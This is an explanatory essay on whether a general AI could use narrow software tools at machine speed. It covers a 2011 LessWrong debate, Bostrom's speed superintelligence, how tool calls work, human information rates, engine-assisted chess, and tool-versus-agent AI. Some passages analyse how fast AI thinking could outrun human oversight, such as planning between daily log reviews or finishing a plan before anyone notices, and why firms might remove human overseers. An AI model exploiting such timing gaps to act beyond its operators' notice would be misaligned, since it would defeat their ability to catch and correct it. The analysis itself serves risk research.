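# Could a general AI use narrow AI tools at machine speed, and can its thinking be sped up?

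## What does the claim say, and what does it assume?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work that people do, including tasks that are new to it. Most software consists of narrow tools, which are programs built for a single purpose. A chess engine plays chess, a calculator multiplies, a protein-structure predictor turns a string of amino acids into a shape, and none of them can do another's job. Many arguments about the risk from AGI rely on the claim that a general system, being software itself, would use narrow tools as directly as a person uses their own memory. According to the claim, it would do so at machine speed, meaning a pace set by computers and networks with no person in the loop, and its own thinking would run much faster than a person's.

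Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a recent version of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January 2026 as a warning to the world. The "powerful AI" he describes would have everything that a person working remotely has (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, the internet) and would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the AI deals with, may limit it. Much of the dispute is about how far these delays would reduce the AI's speed advantage.

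### One calculator, two users

A shopkeeper who multiplies 4,729 by 86 on a calculator might take ten seconds to press the keys and read the answer, 406,694. The multiplication itself takes a tiny fraction of a second. A short program that calls the same calculator passes it the two numbers and gets the result back without using keys or a display. This cuts the latency, which is the delay between a request and its result, from ten seconds to almost nothing, although the calculator multiplies no faster than before.

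If the shopkeeper hires a thousand clerks with a thousand calculators, they will do a thousand multiplications in those same ten seconds. Throughput, the total work done per second, has gone up a thousandfold, and the latency of each multiplication has not changed at all. For some jobs the clerks are useless. Take a savings account worked out year by year, where each year's interest depends on last year's closing balance. Thirty years means thirty multiplications in a row, five minutes at ten seconds each, and the clerk for year two has nothing to key in until the clerk for year one has finished. The pace at which a chain like this advances is its serial speed. (With a fixed interest rate, a formula jumps straight to year thirty, so a method can use more steps than the problem needs.)

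The short program also didn't have to decide what to multiply, because a programmer had already decided. A general system has to work out that it needs a multiplication, put the request into a form the calculator accepts, and interpret the result. If that takes two seconds a step, calculating all thirty years takes a minute, and it would still take about a minute with a calculator a million times faster. The speed of computer arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how fast a general system would get through a problem that includes arithmetic.

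### The quarrel of 2011

Two commenters argued about most of this in 2011 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), had started to collect objections to the idea that an AI able to improve AI would set off very rapid improvements. One came from the physicist David Deutsch, who saw no reason to single out AI when billions of humans already exist. Muehlhauser answered that "mere digitality" would be transformative on its own, by which he meant speed, easy copying and goal coordination.

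The commenter Logos01, who later became the sceptic, began by remarking enthusiastically that AGI would allow trillions of general intelligences where there are now billions. The other commenter, faul_sname, initially doubted that anyone could afford them. The lowest estimate faul_sname had seen for the computing power of a brain was 38 petaflops (38 million billion operations a second), which would have required just under $70 million of hardware for one mind at the prices of the time. But faul_sname added that even one "human equivalent" AI would almost certainly far exceed people in certain domains, especially those where specialised programs already beat them, such as mathematics and chess.

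Logos01 replied that this does not follow, because an AI that needs as much computation as a human would quite likely have to replicate all the computation that goes on in a human, and would not necessarily have better access to calculators and storage than a human has. The two disagreed partly because they were talking about different machines. Logos01 counted whole brain emulations, which are simulations of a brain detailed enough to behave as the brain does, as a form of AGI, while faul_sname counted them as people. The point about replicating computation applies to some extent to an emulation, but not to the tools it uses. A pocket calculator multiplies without replicating anything a brain does, and an emulation linked to one could use it to multiply.

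So faul_sname laid the argument out in steps. An emulation could do at least as well as a person with a computer and a programming language. The way people use computers is horribly inefficient: a thought becomes code, the code becomes finger movements, the answer comes back as pixels, and the visual cortex turns the pixels into shapes before anyone can read a meaning into them. More efficient connections exist, which would at least get around the limits of typing and of sight. (A third commenter, lessdazed, put in that people can improve their connections to computers too, if more awkwardly than an AGI could.)

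Logos01 attacked the last step, calling it a "deep myth" that AGIs will automatically be "hooked into" databases. Someone could certainly build such a link, Logos01 argued, but nothing guarantees it, and a word processor does not beat video games merely because it sits on a computer. This is right about software, since two programs on one machine don't interact until somebody connects them. But the argument about risk depends on people building the connections, which they may have every commercial reason to do, and not on the connections appearing by themselves.

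Logos01 also objected that a better connection would save little time, because forming a sentence is hardly quicker than speaking it and shorthand typists already keep up with live conversation. This suggests that fingers can match the rate at which a human brain produces sentences, but it is very weak evidence about how fast a machine could produce them. Logos01 expected early brain emulations to be slower than brains, because the neuron simulations of the time ran each neural event more slowly than real neurons do. That was a fair inference from the software of 2011, but it concerns only one route to AGI. Amodei expects powerful AI to be similar in form to today's language models, which do not simulate neurons one by one.

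faul_sname ended the exchange by saying they did not believe that access comes automatically. In their view, people can use the same resources as an AGI, only less directly, and directness is a matter of degree. For example, a pocket calculator is a more direct connection than mailing a query and waiting four to six weeks for the same answer. This claim is much weaker than the original one, and much better, because it replaces a yes-or-no question about what software can access with a question about latency, which people can measure.

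### Five assumptions

Much of the confusion in that thread comes from treating as one claim what is really a bundle. Somebody who says that an AGI would use narrow tools at machine speed, and to great effect, has assumed all of the following:

1. The system can reach the tools. A connection exists, and the system holds whatever permissions and passwords it requires.
2. It uses them well. It picks a suitable tool, puts the right question to it, and notices when the answer is wrong.
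3. Its own thinking is fast on the hardware that exists.
4. Better hardware could make that thinking faster still.
5. The world does not hold it back. Other people, websites, laboratories and deliveries respond quickly enough for fast thinking to pay.

None of these guarantees the others. Most new employees have access without skill. They may be able to log in to every database in the firm on their first morning without knowing which one holds the invoices. An excellent system running on a computer with no network has skill without access. Logos01 predicted that early AGIs would resemble Karl Childers, the intellectually disabled hero of the film *Sling Blade*, more than Sherlock Holmes. That is a doubt about skill, and it would stand even if engineers had connected the system to everything. The remark about being "hooked into" databases raises a doubt about access, which would apply even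 to an AGI as capable as Holmes.

A system can also think slowly and use fast tools. For example, an emulation might run at a hundredth of the speed of a brain but have a direct link to a calculator. A person needs about a second to decide to multiply two 100-digit numbers, so the emulation would need about 100 seconds. It would still finish hours before a person working on paper, who would have to work out 10,000 single-digit products. The emulation would be superhuman at arithmetic but far too slow for normal conversation.

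A system's present speed does not determine how much faster it could become. The slow neuron simulations of 2011 showed where emulations would start, but left open how fast they might become. A system could also think much faster than people today and already be close to the fastest that any chip could run it. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, repeats the book's figure that computer components are ten million times faster than neurons. This familiar comparison bears only on the room for improvement. One step of thought may take any number of component operations, so we cannot infer from the ratio how fast a given system thinks.

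As for the outside world, the writer Kevin Kelly has an objection that grants fast thinking altogether. As *Superintelligence 6*, the following post in the same series, reports it, speeding up thought cannot speed up progress very much, because progress will soon be waiting on slower processes. A little arithmetic shows how this works. Let a task consist of $n$ rounds, one after another, and in each round let the system think, wait for a tool, and wait for something outside the computer. The total time is

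$$T = n\,(t_{\text{think}} + t_{\text{tool}} + t_{\text{world}}).$$

If a round consists of 10 seconds of thinking, 1 second of running the tool and 9 seconds of outside waiting, it takes 20 seconds. Making the thinking a hundred times faster cuts the round to 10.1 seconds, which is not quite twice as fast. On a task with no outside wait, such as checking a long calculation, the same improvement cuts the round from 11 seconds to 1.1, a tenfold gain. These numbers are invented, but the gain does depend on the task, so "how much faster would an AGI be?" has no single answer, even for one system.

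In 2011 the two commenters argued about access, skill and current speed. They discussed future hardware almost entirely in terms of what a mind would cost to run, and neither asked whether the rest of the world could keep up with a faster one. Amodei's definition includes access and skill, gives a number for speed, and treats the world's pace as uncertain.

### Speed superintelligence

Bostrom states the speed part of the claim most clearly. He distinguishes three forms that a greatly superhuman intellect might take, one of which he calls speed superintelligence. Pablo's wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Speed superintelligence*, briefly defines this as a system with the abilities of an ordinary human mind that works at a far higher speed. Bostrom has in mind a difference of roughly several orders of magnitude. The other two forms are collective superintelligence, in which many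 smaller intellects work together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. In the passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes, an emulation at 10,000 times the speed of a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. The sums are about right. Ten hours of reading shrink to 3.6 seconds, and eight hours stretch to some 900 years of unbroken thought. To the slower of these two minds a falling teacup would seem to drift towards the carpet for several hours. (That one is generous: a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which makes an hour and a quarter.)

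These examples make assumptions that the definition does not contain. The book has to be a digital file, because nobody can turn the pages of a paper book in a few seconds. The thesis cannot require experiments, interviews or an archive with fixed opening hours. Bostrom sees the difficulty, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post, summarises his answer. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope in part by being very small or by living in a virtual world. The post also supposes that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but this is true only if web pages also load ten times faster.

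The definition also doesn't mention tools. A mind that does everything a human does, only faster, might still have to use a calculator by pressing keys, as the shopkeeper does, though it would press them sooner.

Yorick Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College in London, found it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. He suggested that a superintelligence might owe more to a very large memory with good indexing and retrieval, and that speed can always be increased "with enough parallelism". The suggestion about memory seems reasonable, but the remark about parallelism is true only of throughput, not of serial speed, as the example of the thousand clerks and the savings account shows. *Superintelligence 5* makes the same distinction between Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. Adding more minds works only when the task can be split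 into parts, requires more communication, and cannot finish an indivisible piece of work as soon as one fast mind can.

A reader in the discussion thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* asked instead whether quality differs from speed at all. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out, step by step, any computation that a machine can, so perhaps a mind of higher quality only gets through the same steps radically faster. This is hard to refute in principle, but in practice the person would be following instructions that they need not understand and probably could not have written, and Bostrom's definition covers only human thinking, sped up.

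### Why speed matters to risk

People control machines partly by noticing that something has gone wrong and acting before the damage spreads. Both steps take time, mostly because somebody has to read an alert, believe it, reach a colleague, and get permission to shut something down. If a security team needs a week for this, a system that thinks at ten times human speed has the equivalent of ten weeks to plan, and one that thinks at a hundred times human speed has nearly two years. If an operator reads the logs every morning, the faster system has the equivalent of a hundred days to think between readings.

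Amodei builds this into his account of the danger. He asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a "country of geniuses", some 50 million of them, appears in the world with a time advantage over every other country. His speed figures vary. He defines the AI as working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but when he discusses the time advantage he says AI systems operate hundreds of times faster than people, and in the same sentence that the country can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Perhaps waiting on slow software and slow people accounts for the difference, though he does not explain it. The spread matters to a security adviser because, over a weekend, a factor of ten gives the other side about three weeks of thinking and a factor of three hundred gives it more than a year and a half.

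Speed alone doesn't give a system a motive to act against its operators, and Amodei treats what the geniuses intend as a separate question. Thinking faster also doesn't always mean acting faster. If every action has to wait for a stranger's reply or a delivery, a system that has already done two years of thinking must still carry out its plan at an ordinary pace, which gives people some chance of noticing. A system could finish before anyone reads the morning's logs if its whole plan runs through software that responds in milliseconds.

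## Does being software give an AI direct access to other software?

The AI systems closest to generality today are language models, and a language model on its own can't use any other program. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. When a model appears to use a calculator or search a database, a separate program reads the text the model has written, runs the calculation or search, and returns the answer as more text. This exchange is called a tool call. It can be far quicker than a person at a keyboard, but it is less direct than remembering something, because the model has to write a request and read the reply.

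### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a shop's online assistant whether a parcel has left the warehouse. Before the conversation starts, the shop's software puts a description of each available tool into the model's context, which is all the text the model takes as input. Each description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two about what it does, and the inputs it needs, such as an order number and a postcode. The software then adds the customer's question.

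The model produces its reply in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Each forward pass, one run of the model's computation from input to output, gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If training has gone well, the most likely continuation of a question about a parcel is a request to the order database. This request consists of a marker that opens a tool call, the name of the tool, the order number, the postcode and a closing marker.

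So far the model has only written a text request, which has no effect unless another program acts on it. When the closing marker appears, the shop's software stops the model, checks that the assistant has permission, and queries the database. The model doesn't run during the query. The software then pastes the database's record into the context as text, and the next forward pass takes in the record along with everything before it. The model then writes that the parcel left on Tuesday.

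The current standard for these connections is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024. It gives programmers a common format for describing tools, calling them and returning their results, so the owner of a database can write one connector that works with every AI product that follows the protocol. This saves work, but somebody still has to install the connector and provide a password.

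### How a model learns when to ask

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a language model five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. The only requirements were that each tool's inputs and outputs could be written as text and that the researchers had a few demonstrations of its use. In one example, the model has to complete a sentence about 400 people out of 1,400 who passed a test. It writes a request to divide 400 by 1,400, the software interrupts it to insert the answer, 0.29, and the model continues with "29%".

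Nobody had marked by hand the places where a call would help. Schick and colleagues had the model itself scatter possible calls through a large body of ordinary text, ran all of them, and kept those that made the following words easier to predict. The measure was the model's loss, which is high when the model has given the actual next words a low probability. Let $L_i^{+}$ be the loss after position $i$ when the model has both the call and its result. Let $L_i^{-}$ be the lower of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. They kept a call only if

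$$L_i^{-} - L_i^{+} \ge \tau_f,$$

where $\tau_f$ is a threshold that they chose for each tool. Because of the second comparison, a call earns no credit if merely writing out the question would have helped as much as the answer did. They then trained the model further on the text with the surviving calls in it.

The loss covered only the next five tokens and weighted the first most heavily. A call's result therefore had to be useful almost immediately, which suits looking up a name or a percentage. A call whose result matters only a page later, as is often true of the early steps of a plan, would have failed the test.

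Schick and colleagues tested the trained model on three sets of short statements with a missing fact. It beat the best comparable model without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 percentage points, and also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times its size. With its tool calls switched off, it did about as well as ordinary models of its size, so the training had taught it to use tools but had taught it few of the missing facts.

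The model used the question-answering tool in 98.1% of cases, partly because of how the test was set up. The software started a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if it wasn't the most likely, and it allowed only one call per input to prevent endless calls. Schick and colleagues also disabled one of the model's five tools, Wikipedia search, because the test statements came from Wikipedia. In the terms of the 2011 dispute, the model had access to a suitable tool but still needed outside help to use it skilfully.

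Access to more software can also make the software harder to use well. Five tools take little space to describe, but if an office offered its assistant 500 tools, and each description took 150 tokens, the descriptions would fill 75,000 tokens of context before anyone asked a question. Several tools would probably look alike, such as three that search for a customer, and the model would have to tell them apart from a sentence or two of description. The office could instead provide one tool that searches a catalogue of the others. This would shorten the context, but it would require an extra call, and a bad search would fail to find the right tool.

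### One call against the clock

The parcel enquiry gives a rough idea of how much time a tool call saves. In this example, the request is 60 tokens long, or about 45 words, and the model writes 50 tokens a second. The person types 51 words a minute, the average a Finnish team found in 2018 from 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers, as The New York Times (2024) reported. The other figures in the table are invented, including a reading speed of 300 words a minute and a reply of 60 words.

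| Step | Language model | Person at a keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | 1.2 s | 53 s |
| Running the database query | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Taking in the reply | 0.2 s | 12 s |
| Total | 1.5 s | 65 s |

The model is about 43 times faster, although the database runs at the same speed for both. Roughly four fifths of the gap comes from writing the request, but a well-run shop wouldn't make its staff type 45 words to find a parcel. A clerk who scans a barcode might spend one second on the request and finish in 13 seconds, nearly all of it reading. A good part of the model's lead therefore comes from comparing it with a person using a bad interface.

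The model loses most of its lead if it first writes out 500 tokens of reasoning about which tool to use. That takes ten seconds, so it finishes less than two seconds before the clerk with the scanner. Its lead is much larger when the reply is long. A person needs 20 minutes to read 6,000 words, whereas a model processes its input tokens together instead of one after another, and might be ready to continue within seconds.

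For repetitive work, a clerk and a model can both write a short program that queries the database ten thousand times. Once the program is running, its speed doesn't depend on how fast the clerk types or the model generates tokens. A fast connection to the tool matters most when each request depends on a new judgement about the last reply.

### How fast can people exchange information with a machine?

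It isn't obvious how much of the clerk's minute is spent typing and how much is spent thinking. In 2011 faul_sname expected better connections to get around the limits of typing and sight, and Logos01 replied that people form sentences hardly faster than they speak them. For human brains, the measurements support Logos01 more than people might expect from their sense that they think faster than they type.

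The best-known estimate is that people operate at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, start from an expert typist who manages 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, which gives

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

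By the same calculation, the average typist in the Finnish study manages about 4 bits a second. Basing the calculation on the number of keys on the keyboard would give a figure that is much too high, because typists slow down drastically when they have to copy random characters.

Zheng and Meister collected estimates for many other activities, among them these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
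| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects, over half a second | 30–50 |

The cube is the most informative of these examples because it separates looking from moving. A record holder spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube and the remaining 7.3 solving it with his eyes covered. A cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. Inspection took over two fifths of the total time, when it should have taken only a small fraction if hands were the bottleneck.

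The figure of about 10 bits a second is rough. Reading and object recognition run at three to five times that rate, and the same collection gives 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages, three times its figure for listening to English. Much of the difference between the two speech figures comes from what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for its words.

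The figure also depends on how well one can predict the next word. In *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, Kamper (2026) used language models to estimate how many bits a second it takes to transmit the content of English audiobooks. His best result with a small model was 28.07, and a much larger model working from ordinary spelling lowered it to 25.26. His readers speak about 163 words a minute, almost the same pace that Zheng and Meister assume for listening. The gap between their 13 bits a second and his 28 therefore comes from the information per word, which they assume is about 5 bits and he measured at about 10. By his measurement, the typist's 10 bits a second might be nearer 20.

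This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with a machine, because the bits per word cancel out when both are writing English. At fifty tokens a second, the model in the example writes about 37 words a second, nearly 19 times as fast as the expert typist, who writes two.

Some critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what a nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the estimate for conscious tasks, and putting a question to a database is a conscious task. (Nobody wants the calculator to know how a shopkeeper keeps her balance.)

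The estimate may also miss thoughts that don't show up in behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, a paper on implants that connect brains to computers, points out that the estimate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses but not how hard. Existing measurements all come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they leave open whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside. Jiang doubts that such a stream runs orders of magnitude faster than behaviour, partly because brains evolved to control bodies at the speed bodies can move, but treats the question as unsettled.

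Elon Musk has said that his implant company, Neuralink, aims to build a high-bandwidth link between brain and computer because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain will still communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

The implants and sensors in use so far are far from adequate to test this. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured how well people pointed at targets with a mouse and with a brain-computer interface. They achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second with the mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with the interface. So a connection that bypasses the hand can be worse than the hand, although this one device is weak evidence about the best that engineers could build.

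If the prediction is right, a brain emulation running at ordinary speed would gain little from a direct link to a calculator. It would skip the key presses but still take about as long as a person to decide what to ask. A language model doesn't have this limit, because its hardware sets how fast it produces requests. Organisers of StarCraft tournaments have had to deal with this difference in speed. According to Zheng and Meister, programs may play against people through the same interfaces only if they are slowed to a rate of actions that people can sustain. The 2011 argument for better connections therefore works best for machines that aren't copies of people, which is the opposite of how faul_sname presented it.

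### Three depths of integration

Today's products normally combine a general system with a narrow ability through text requests, which are the shallowest way to do it. Their main advantage is that the same tool works with any model, and a model can use a new tool as soon as somebody describes it in words. Each request uses tokens and takes time, and the model may copy a number wrongly into the request or misread the reply. Text requests also leave a record that people can read, which helps them supervise the system.

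A developer can instead train the skill into the model, so that it produces the answer in ordinary forward passes without calling a tool. Every language model has already picked up some arithmetic, some translation and a great many facts from its training text. But the trained skill may be worse than the tool. Schick and colleagues built their system because the models of 2023 struggled with arithmetic and factual lookup, which much simpler programs do well. Training a skill also takes training examples and computation, and may disturb other skills. Nor can it supply information that changes after training ends, such as today's date, which is why their system included a calendar.

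The deepest integration would connect a tool to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next during a forward pass. The calculator would read its inputs from these numbers and write its result back into them, without any request appearing as text. Someone who compares a tool to their own memory is probably picturing something like this. At 50 tokens a second, a forward pass takes about 20 milliseconds, so the answer could arrive in that time instead of the second and a half in the table.

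Products in general use don't connect their tools this way, for good engineering reasons. A calculator needs exact digits, while activations represent numbers in a form that no one designed and that differs from model to model. For every new model, an engineer would have to train one translator from activations to digits and another from digits to activations. Training is also awkward because the usual method adjusts each part of a system by calculating how a tiny change in it would alter the final error, and many useful programs don't respond smoothly to tiny changes. A database, for example, either finds order 58213 or doesn't. A tool that takes three seconds to run would also hold up the forward pass for three seconds.

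Jiang describes a further difficulty with reading brains that seems likely to apply to models too. An implant that reads a person's language areas may pick up a word that is only one of several candidates, or one the person is about to suppress. The person still has to select and confirm what they mean to say. A model's activations may likewise carry several candidate numbers at once, and a calculator connected to them could use a number the model would never have written. Writing out the request makes the model choose one number, which is part of why writing is slow.

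So AI models ordinarily have either slow access to excellent tools or fast access to imitations of those tools that they have developed internally. To use narrow programs as directly as its own memory, an AGI would need the speed of the imitations and the accuracy of the real tools. Nothing rules this out, and it might not even be very hard for arithmetic, but it doesn't follow from both being software, because it takes an engineering project for each tool and each model.

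### Word processors and video games

As far as access goes, the way tool calls work supports Logos01's comparison with a word processor that can't beat video games. A language model can write a correct database request, but it can't retrieve any records without surrounding software to run it.

The comparison is a weak reason to expect AGIs to lack tools. A word processor fails at video games mainly because it has no ability to play them, so connecting it to a game wouldn't help. A general system can, by definition, learn unfamiliar tasks, so a large part of what it lacks is the connection. That connection has also turned out to be fairly simple. Schick and colleagues needed only tools that take and return text, plus a handful of demonstrations, and today a written description often replaces the demonstrations. A system that writes good code could write some of its own connectors, if it had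 the passwords and the permission to run them. If a program has no text interface, a system that can interpret a screen and operate a mouse can use the program as people do, though this takes more steps than a text interface would.

The reply in the original thread, that directness is a matter of degree, fits the evidence better than either side's starting position. The query by post that faul_sname imagined takes roughly four to six weeks. The person at the keyboard takes about a minute, which is some 40,000 to 60,000 times faster. The tool call in the example is about 43 times faster than that, and a calculator inside the forward pass would be another 75 times faster. Measured by these factors, most of the speedup from the letter to the built-in calculator came when people got desktop computers, decades ago. The remaining steps are still large enough to matter in work that needs thousands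 of exchanges.

### Does an ability lose efficiency inside an agent?

Alexander Kruel made a more theoretical objection in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, posted to LessWrong in 2011. He grants that narrow programs beat people at their specialities but denies that anyone can therefore combine them effectively into one coherent agent. He suggests that a program with a single ability can settle into the best way of exercising it, while the noise and looseness that make a mind general also keep it from doing any one task with full efficiency. If you place an ability inside an agent, he concludes, "you decrease its efficiency dramatically."

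Kruel offers no measurements, and his argument rests on an analogy with physical systems that relax towards equilibrium. It also doesn't distinguish between two ways of giving an agent an ability. He has a point if the agent absorbs the ability, as when a language model learns arithmetic from text. A model with billions of parameters that sometimes gets a long multiplication wrong is a very inefficient calculator. But a separate tool works as well as before when the agent calls it, so a chess engine plays no worse when a language model supplies the position.

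What an agent adds in that case is overhead, and the loss depends on how long the tool runs. Measuring efficiency by time alone,

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{t_{\text{tool}}}{t_{\text{tool}} + t_{\text{call}}},$$

where $t_{\text{call}}$ is the time the agent spends writing the request and taking in the reply. In the table above that was 1.4 seconds. For a multiplication that takes a millionth of a second, the efficiency is less than one in a million, so Kruel's "dramatically" is if anything too mild. For a chess engine that analyses a position for an hour, the same 1.4 seconds cost about 0.04%.

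An agent can also lose accuracy when it passes a problem to a tool. If the model puts a bishop on the wrong square when it describes a chess position, the engine will spend its hour flawlessly analyzing the wrong position. This is a real drawback of generality, and a faster engine doesn't reduce it. But the error comes from a careless request, and people who use chess engines make it too.

One commenter under the post asked why these properties of narrow programs matter when "no one is discussing combining them". That objection is out of date, since combining them is now ordinary practice. Part of Kruel's post is out of date too. He asked why nobody had seen a learning program teach itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter answered that this had since happened. That success shows that a program can acquire a narrow skill without human examples, but it doesn't undermine his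 main point. A program that has taught itself only chess is still a narrow tool, and a general system still has to query it for an evaluation of a position.

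## Does a general AI with narrow tools do better than a person with the same tools?

If a general system and a person have the same tools, such as a chess engine, any difference between their results comes from how they choose a tool, query it, check its output and combine that output with what else they know. A general system could do all this slightly worse than a person and still get better results, because it can do it faster or more often.

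A fair test would give both sides the same tools, computing budget and deadline. It would also include the tool running on its own, and a person and a general AI working together, since a mixed team might beat either alone. Chess players have tried some of these combinations against each other since the 1990s.

### Chess players with engines

In advanced chess, a human player consults an engine during the game. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern summarises its history in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the engine to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters came to leave most of the play to the engine, but they still added a good deal by choosing among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes that the opposing engine could exploit, even slips of the mouse, increasingly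 decided games. Humans now contribute mostly by preparing before the game, for example by looking for new opening moves.

Gwern gives no win rates, so the account is better evidence for the order of events than for the size of the effect. But a short calculation shows why a helper of constant skill can turn into a liability. Suppose the engine picks a bad move with probability $e$. The person corrects a share $c$ of the bad moves, but also replaces a share $w$ of the good moves with bad ones. Checking the engine helps only if

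$$c\,e > w\,(1 - e).$$

Suppose a person checking a chess engine's moves corrects half of the bad ones and spoils 5% of the good ones (both figures are invented). If the engine errs on 20 moves in 100, the person corrects ten and spoils four. If a later engine errs on only two, the same person corrects one and spoils about five, so the pair plays about four more bad moves than the engine would alone. Once the engine's error rate falls below about 9%, the person does more harm than good, even though they haven't become worse at chess. A stronger engine's remaining mistakes are probably also harder to spot, which would make the person even less helpful than these figures suggest.

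A person can stay useful alongside a very good tool by overruling it only when they have information it lacks. This is rare in chess, where nearly everything relevant is on the board. In most other work, people more often have such information, such as something a customer said on the phone that was never entered in the database.

This history is evidence that a narrow program can do better alone than with a human partner, but it includes no general AI, so it doesn't show that a general system would be a better partner. The same inequality would apply to a language model that second-guessed a chess engine. Unless the model played chess extremely well, it would probably do best to play the engine's moves unchanged.

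### Tool AIs and agents

Gwern uses the chess story in a broader argument about "tool AI", a term apparently introduced in 2011 by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. A tool AI, which may be narrow or general, gives people information but takes no action itself. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. An agent AI would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought a general AI in tool mode could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

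Gwern predicts that people will switch to agents anyway, partly for economic reasons. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, the firm can at most double its trading speed while it keeps the overseer. Overseers are also hard to recruit in large numbers, as the US Air Force found when it needed pilots to watch over its drones. On this argument, an AI that is worse than a person in many respects can still replace them if it is much better in one that matters, such as cost or speed. So a firm's decision to remove human overseers isn't good evidence that the AI gets better results alone.

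Some of Gwern's examples are also weaker than they look. Gwern doubts that pilots make flying safer on balance, because human error causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents. But accident counts include the flights that pilots' mistakes brought down and leave out every flight on which a pilot corrected the autopilot and landed normally.

Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute, and when to consult an outside program or database. In statistics, choosing each measurement based on earlier results can bring gains of 50% or more over dividing the effort evenly. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool AI, since it can decline to act and then behaves just like one.

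The same proof would show that a person with a chess engine can never do worse than the engine, because the person can always play the engine's first choice. Players after 2007 had that option and still lost games by overriding the engine. Being able to leave the engine's choice alone helps little if the person can't tell when to do so. Gwern does require that the agent have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, but most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

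The argument from intelligence is also weaker against people with tools than against tools that aren't allowed to act. A scientist with a database already chooses what to look up next and when to stop. An AI with the same database outperforms her only if it makes those choices better or faster, which the proof doesn't establish.

### Many services, or a thousand networks

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which people don't need a single general agent. In Alexander's summary (*Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, 2019), superintelligent AI might consist of services that each perform a specific task, and these might be safer and easier to control, although people could still misuse them.

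In later notes, Drexler describes how such an organisation could work. Some models propose plans, others criticise them and help choose one, and task-specific agents carry it out in small steps with fixed budgets and schedules. People set the goals and revise the plans as results come in. He grants that a single agent may be efficient at board games and driving, where decisions follow each other quickly. His claim is about long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

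Drexler adds that dividing the labour doesn't mean dividing the competence, and that a large model of any capability could fill any of the roles. This makes his position easier to defend, but it moves away from the claim that people with narrow tools can match a general AI. If general models do the planning, the criticism and the execution, the remaining question is whether one system should do all three. Drexler thinks that merging the roles into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and would only seem simpler, but he gives no measurements. He seems clearly right about auditing, since few people would let a contractor inspect its own work. The case for separating planning from execution is less obvious, because information can be lost at each handover.

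An agent can also call the services. A company that buys thirty of them for its staff has built most of the connections an agent would need, and can then let the agent try the job. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum post, makes the related safety point that anybody who can build well-behaved general systems could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents, whether or not either is made of tools. The post also quotes Drexler's disclaimer that he assumes worries about agents are important.

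*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a prize on forecasts about AI, goes further than Drexler. It offers a bet that 1,000 different narrow networks will outperform one "bloated, slow, single instance of an AGI" at any real business or military objective, given equal training data, computing power and memory. It argues that a general network takes longer to train and check, and that each request has to pass through the whole network.

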